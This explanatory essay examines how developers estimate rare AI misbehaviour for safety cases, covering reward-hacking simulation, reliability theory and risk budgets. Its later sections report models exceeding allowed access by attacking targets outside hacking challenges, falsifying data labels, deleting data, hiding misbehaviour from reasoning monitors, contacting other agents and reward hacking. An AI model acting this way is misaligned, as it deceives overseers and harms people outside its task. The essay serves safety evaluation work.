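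SimHack, the researchers' simulator, gives each training problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using effects learned from earlier runs. A rewarded hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight unseen recipes on the larger one. Its predictions were off by an average of 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for predictions based on five runs of the larger model on each recipe. SimHack also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85. Both methods had zero error on one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because hacking never took over before training ended. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error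 would be 12.9 percent.

The researchers used SimHack's predictions to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, these orderings delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard orderings.

The starting probabilities still matter, because SimHack uses them as an input. Deng and colleagues estimated them from 1,024 rollouts per problem in the main setting, about a million in total. SimHack also requires earlier runs on the same set of problems in which hacking has already emerged, so it can't predict a hack that nobody has seen. In addition, 1,024 rollouts aren't enough to distinguish a probability of one in 100,000 from one in a million on any single problem.

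### A warning sign during reinforcement learning

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides the best evidence for a trend in real reinforcement learning, though it doesn't measure the probability of hacking directly. Beigi, Jin and Huang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how it exploited the tests. The checkpoint's score was the share of solutions for which judges rated all three replies highly.

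This score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before the hacking rate reached a sustained 25 percent. Even among checkpoints with hacking rates below 5 percent, the score predicted later hacking. Twenty steps later, the average rate was 37 percent for those with high scores and 5 percent for those with low scores.

The score also showed a risk that remained after hacking had almost stopped. When the researchers switched to complete tests at step 180, hacking fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the score barely changed. After they restored the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, although it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

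However, the score measures whether a model can recognise and explain a cheat, not how likely it is to cheat. It also relied on known loopholes, and a hacking rate just under 5 percent is easy to detect with a few hundred rollouts. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change when the probability of hacking was 10^−5.

### Level, trend or neither?

The level of a small probability, multiplied by the planned number of rollouts, indicates whether the behaviour is likely to occur often enough for training to reinforce it. This requires a good estimate. For a run of a million rollouts, EleutherAI's first estimate would give 0.003 expected exploits, while the counted rate would give 290. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't be enough to predict when the behaviour becomes common, because that also depends on the training recipe and on luck.

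The trend is more promising as a warning, but no study covered here has followed a behaviour in reinforcement learning from a measured probability near 10^−5 until it became common. The OLMo run comes closest. Amplification gave an early warning there, but the behaviour was still rare when training ended. A rising estimate is therefore a good reason to draw more samples and check the scoring program for loopholes, but not yet a reliable forecast.

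A flat estimate is even weaker evidence of how common a behaviour will be later in training. In the worked example, the probability stays at exactly one in 100,000 for an average of 100 steps from the start, and the hack takes over about 110 steps after that.

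## When do small probabilities matter for a safety case?

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can tell if a rising probability will become a common behaviour. The developer can justify that decision with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, or the conditions under which the arguments hold. The developer typically writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

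Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a developer whose test found no failures still has to explain why that evidence is enough. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. Critics there complain that the cases can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review.

### Which arguments depend on a low rate?

*Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes between arguments based on inability, control and trustworthiness. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. A low rate of harmful answers in ordinary use isn't evidence for this, because a model that refuses 999,999 times in a million may still know the answer. One correct answer usually refutes the argument, unless the model got it by luck, as when it guesses a four-digit code correctly once in 10,000 tries.

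A control argument is the claim that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model or its users pursued their best available strategy. Because this is a worst-case claim, it depends on the chance that the safeguards fail rather than on the model's usual rate of bad answers. That chance can also be too small to measure by counting failures.

A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't. This argument depends directly on a low rate of bad behaviour, so a hidden shift in the model's probabilities can undermine it. The same is true of any claim that a model refuses dangerous requests.

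*Safety Cases* predicts that developers will rely mostly on inability at first, then on control and finally on trustworthiness. The reason, according to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), is that inability and control arguments both require a model's capabilities to stay below some threshold. In early 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treated inability arguments about cyberattacks as a near-term priority. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated that model's cyber capability as Critical, which rules out an inability argument about cyberattacks. OpenAI now describes the model's alignment as the main way to avoid harm from misaligned behaviour in a large public release, with monitoring as an additional layer.

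### What a clean test can't establish

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone couldn't solve it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

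The requirement is strict because aircraft fly for so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Language models are easier to test in one respect: a developer can run thousands of rollouts at once, which makes it feasible to test for a failure rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli show that testing takes much less time if a system receives few inputs in use but testers can run them quickly. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. But they also warn that checking whether each output is correct can take longer than producing it, and this applies equally to a judge reading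 a model's answers.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate what a person with no prior knowledge should conclude from a clean test. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of lasting as long again is therefore one half. If the same rule applied to rollouts, then after 1,000 clean answers, the chance that the next 1,000 are all clean would be one half, and the chance that the next million are all clean would be about one in 1,000.

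Someone with good reason to expect failures to be rare could be more optimistic, but the optimism would come mostly from that expectation rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester runs a system for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. The tester would essentially have to believe this before the test began.

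A good record with earlier products can support such a belief, but only modestly. If all n earlier products succeeded, and the tester started with no opinion about the method that produced them, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine safe models in a row, there would still be about a 9 percent chance that the tenth is unsafe. This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software. They find that combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

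When a language model passes a test, the tester can use its log-probabilities to see how likely a particular bad answer was. Conventional software offers no comparable evidence of how close a passing program came to failing.

### A risk budget

To see whether a small probability matters, a developer can multiply it through to the harm it would cause:

expected harm per day = relevant requests per day × elicitation probability × chance that safeguards miss the answer × harm per missed answer.

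The elicitation probability here is an average over the relevant requests. Angell and colleagues cite a news report of about two billion ChatGPT prompts a day, and current use is probably higher. The table applies this volume to a mild harm and a catastrophic one, and in both cases the probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. For the catastrophic harm, it uses Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective of a less than one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. All the numbers except the volume and this objective are invented.

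| | Rude remark | Working help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant requests per day | 2 billion | 100 |
| Chance that safeguards miss the answer | 1 (no safeguards) | 1 in 100 |
| Harm per missed answer | One offended user | 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people |
| Result at one in a million | 2,000 offended users a day | 0.000000037 attacks a year |
| Result at one in 10,000 | 200,000 offended users a day | 0.0000037 attacks a year |
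| Tolerated level | 2 million a day | 0.0000001 attacks a year |
| Clean rollouts needed to show this | 3,000 | 1.1 million |

The hundredfold rise doesn't affect the decision about rude remarks, because the developer in this example tolerates one per 1,000 messages and both versions are far below that. About 3,000 clean rollouts would be enough to support the release. For weapons, the highest acceptable elicitation probability is one in 365,000. The old version meets this limit, but the new version's probability is 37 times higher than the limit allows. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 1.1 million clean rollouts on relevant prompts to show that a version meets it. A test of 1,000 rollouts would probably find no failures in either version.

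A shift changes the decision only if the tolerated rate lies between the old and new rates. If each missed answer had a one in 100 chance of leading to an attack, even the old version would be too dangerous. If society tolerated one such attack in 100,000 years, both versions would pass.

Nobody knows to within a factor of 100 how likely a harmful answer is to lead to an attack, so the uncertainty in the budget can be larger than the shift. This weakens the absolute risk estimates more than it weakens comparisons between versions. If the users, the safeguards and the quality of the harmful answers stay the same, those factors cancel, and a 100-fold rise in the probability of a harmful answer makes the new version 100 times as risky as the old one. A developer who judged the old version acceptable with only a tenfold margin can then conclude that the new one isn't.

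Many harms lie between these two. Suppose a million messages a day come from people in acute distress, and the bad answer encourages self-harm. The same shift would raise the number of such answers from one a day to a hundred. That increase would surely matter to a developer, and a test with 30,000 rollouts on suitable prompts would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one such answer.

### Conditions that make the gap matter more

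High volume is a weaker reason for concern than it seems, because the number of useful answers grows along with the number of failures. The rarest failure that OpenAI's deployment simulation can measure occurs once in 200,000 messages. At two billion messages a day, it would happen 10,000 times a day. If each failure wastes a minute of someone's time, the product is as worthwhile with two billion messages as with two thousand. Volume changes the decision when there is a fixed limit on total harm, such as a limit on deaths per year.

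Small probabilities also matter when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Jones and colleagues consider this case especially important to test for. If the probability of a bad answer to each relevant request rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, the chance of at least one bad answer in a million such requests rises from 1 to 63 percent.

The Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. No language model sampled without truncation could literally meet this standard, because softmax gives every possible answer some probability. A safety case therefore has to state a tolerated probability, however small.

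Retrying is a more limited concern. For someone who makes 1,000 attempts, the same hundredfold shift as in the table raises the chance of success from one in 1,000 to almost one in ten. They also have to recognise a correct answer, which is easy for an insult and hard for a chemical procedure. A company that hosts the model can also watch for repeated attempts. If a monitor has an independent 1 percent chance of flagging each attempt, the chance of making 1,000 attempts unnoticed is about one in 23,000.

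People who download a model's weights can retry a refused request without being monitored, but they seldom need to. Jiang and colleagues found that a little harmful fine-tuning can make the model comply. Retrying therefore matters most on hosted services with weak monitoring.

Changes in the inputs after release can have a larger effect than any of the shifts considered so far. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out, a thirtyfold difference.

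A more precise estimate for the old instructions wouldn't have predicted this. If a developer expects inputs to change, it makes more sense to spend the testing budget on varied prompts than on measuring probabilities on a few prompts to the sixth decimal place.

The most serious errors in a risk budget probably come from failures that share a cause. Multiplying the elicitation probability by the safeguards' average miss rate assumes that elicitation and safeguard misses are independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that one program would catch another's mistakes. Reliability improved much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every program.

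A disguised request for a weapon could likewise get past both the model's training and the classifier that checks its answers. If the classifier misses half of the harmful answers to such requests, instead of one in 100, the old version's risk in the table rises fiftyfold to 0.0000018 attacks a year, which is well over the objective even though the model hasn't changed.

Importance sampling can measure this directly. The developer can run the proposal model's harmful answers through the classifier and add up the weights of those it misses. Dividing by the total number of samples estimates the probability that the model writes a harmful answer and the classifier misses it, without assuming that the two events are independent. The estimate's accuracy depends on the proposal model, which may leave out the kinds of answer that the classifier is most likely to miss.

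Failures can also spread from one agent to another. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began testing whether agents working on separate tasks try to contact each other. In one test built on difficult hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol considered contacting other agents in 43 percent of the runs examined. GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4 percent, and arguably attempted contact in 0.2 percent. If agents can influence each other, one rare failure may lead to many, so multiplying the failure rate by the number of runs will understate how many failures could happen on the worst day.

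Deliberate misbehaviour would also break the budget's assumptions, because a model could save it for the occasions when it would do the most harm.

### Reasons to discount small probabilities

Very improbable text is often useless. The hardest-to-read stories in Dorman and colleagues' experiment were mostly repeated syllables, and the compliant answers that amplification found in the OLMo model were mostly insults. A developer who forecasts a disaster from such outputs would overestimate the risk. To correct for this, the developer can use a judge that counts only answers that could do harm, or assume less harm per missed answer. If one flagged answer in 20 is usable, the risk is a twentieth of the original estimate.

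But rare answers can still be harmful. An unlikely first word can lead to a fluent answer. Angell and colleagues drew their rare answers by ordinary sampling, and their judge rated those answers harmful.

Small probabilities also matter less when harm requires a long plan. Suppose a harmful plan needs five steps, and the model takes each one with a probability of one in 1,000, independently of the others. The probability of the whole plan is one in 10^15. If training made every step ten times as likely, it would still be only one in 10^10. This is a good argument against expecting a model to cause a complicated catastrophe by chance.

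The argument fails if the early steps make the later ones likely. If the first step has a probability of one in 10,000 and each of the other four has a probability of one half, the plan's probability is one in 160,000. The UK AI Security Institute's results show that agents can carry out long harmful sequences far more often than they would if each step were unlikely and independent of the others. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code for a software project outside the challenge, created fake identities, and made legitimate contributions to gain the developers' trust. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real projects, but they still show that the steps aren't independent.

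A developer may also hope to find and fix failures after release, since a gradual rollout can be a very large test. If 1 percent of users get the new version, it answers 20 million messages on the first day. At a rate of one rude remark in 10,000 messages, that makes 2,000 remarks, and if one offended user in 100 complains, the developer gets about 20 complaints. At a rate of one in a million, there would probably be none. The complaints would therefore reveal the hidden shift within a day, with little harm done.

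The developer would learn almost nothing about weapons from the same rollout, because 1 percent of traffic would include about one relevant request a day. If a failure does occur, it may be too late for a patch.

Fixing failures one by one also brings diminishing returns, because the common ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A bad fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the system. Training a language model against one failure may likewise change the probabilities of others.

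Perhaps the best reason for caution is that an estimate of a small probability can be much less reliable than a count. If none of 30,000 independent rollouts shows the behavior, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is one in 10,000. That limit holds however the model works internally, provided that the prompts are representative and the judge is accurate. EleutherAI's first importance-sampling estimate, by contrast, was about 100,000 times too low.

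This makes it reasonable to treat high and low estimates differently. A high estimate should lead a developer to draw more samples and examine the answers that produced it. A low estimate shouldn't replace the upper limit from counting until the developer has checked the method against known probabilities for similar behaviours. In the weapons example, an estimate of one in a million with a possible tenfold error couldn't show that the true probability was below one in 365,000.

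### What developers and evaluators do now

OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra was large enough to catch some shifts of the size considered here. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, complete the final turn. A judge model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, Astra's true rate of flagged misbehaviour is probably 30 to 70 percent lower than Sol's. With this many tasks, a tester would almost certainly see at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, but would have only a 5 percent chance of seeing one that occurs once in a million.

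No run from either model reached the highest severity level, reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, such actions could still occur in up to one run in 18,000. The judge also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, so some of the reduction in flags could reflect worse detection.

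In one hacking test, Astra never attacked the planted decoy targets, whereas Sol mounted substantial attacks in 55.4 percent of runs. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. It added a fuller explanation of this limitation six days after publishing the card.

Some of the tests also account for repeated attempts. OpenAI measures how often a model withstands all n attacks, and Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks, estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts will succeed. On 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content, that estimate was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. Astra scored 99.99 percent on another set of tests, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, and OpenAI describes that score as saturated. The score still means one failure in 10,000, which is the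 riskier model's failure rate in the running example.

The number of samples can determine whether an evaluation detects a rare behavior. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompts explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about one in 6,700. Apollo places little weight on the low rates because it had only three days for testing and Astra often remarked that it was being evaluated.

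Williams and colleagues made forecasts from replayed conversations and stated in advance what they expected to be able to detect. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003 percent (one message in 33,000) or more. Stating this threshold is useful because readers can compare it with the rate that would worry them. For rarer failures, OpenAI still relies on searches for bad behaviour and on tests for particular severe risks.

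*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests in which Anthropic resampled transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. On a separate test of destructive actions, Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are high enough to measure by counting failures.

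For catastrophic risks, Anthropic relies on a broader argument. The sabotage section of its *Risk Report* (2026) starts with prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The alignment test results come next. Littlewood and Strigini's analysis would suggest this order, since tests alone can't justify much confidence about very rare events. Starting with prior expectations also makes the conclusion depend heavily on how closely the new model resembles the earlier ones.

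In a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the overall risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

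Those weeks covered far more varied requests than a test could, so they are good evidence against common failures, but they are much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who has seen four weeks without incident and has no other information should see only a 50% chance of another four. METR had other information, so most of its confidence in a longer period without incident has to come from that.

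A verdict such as "very low" risk can't be entered in a risk budget, because it might mean one in 1,000 a year or one in ten million. A hundredfold increase could be unacceptable in the first case and tolerable in the second. A developer could give a range, since a precise figure might suggest more knowledge than anyone has, and state how large a rise in the underlying probabilities would change the verdict. Reviewers could then check whether the tests were large enough to detect a rise of that size.
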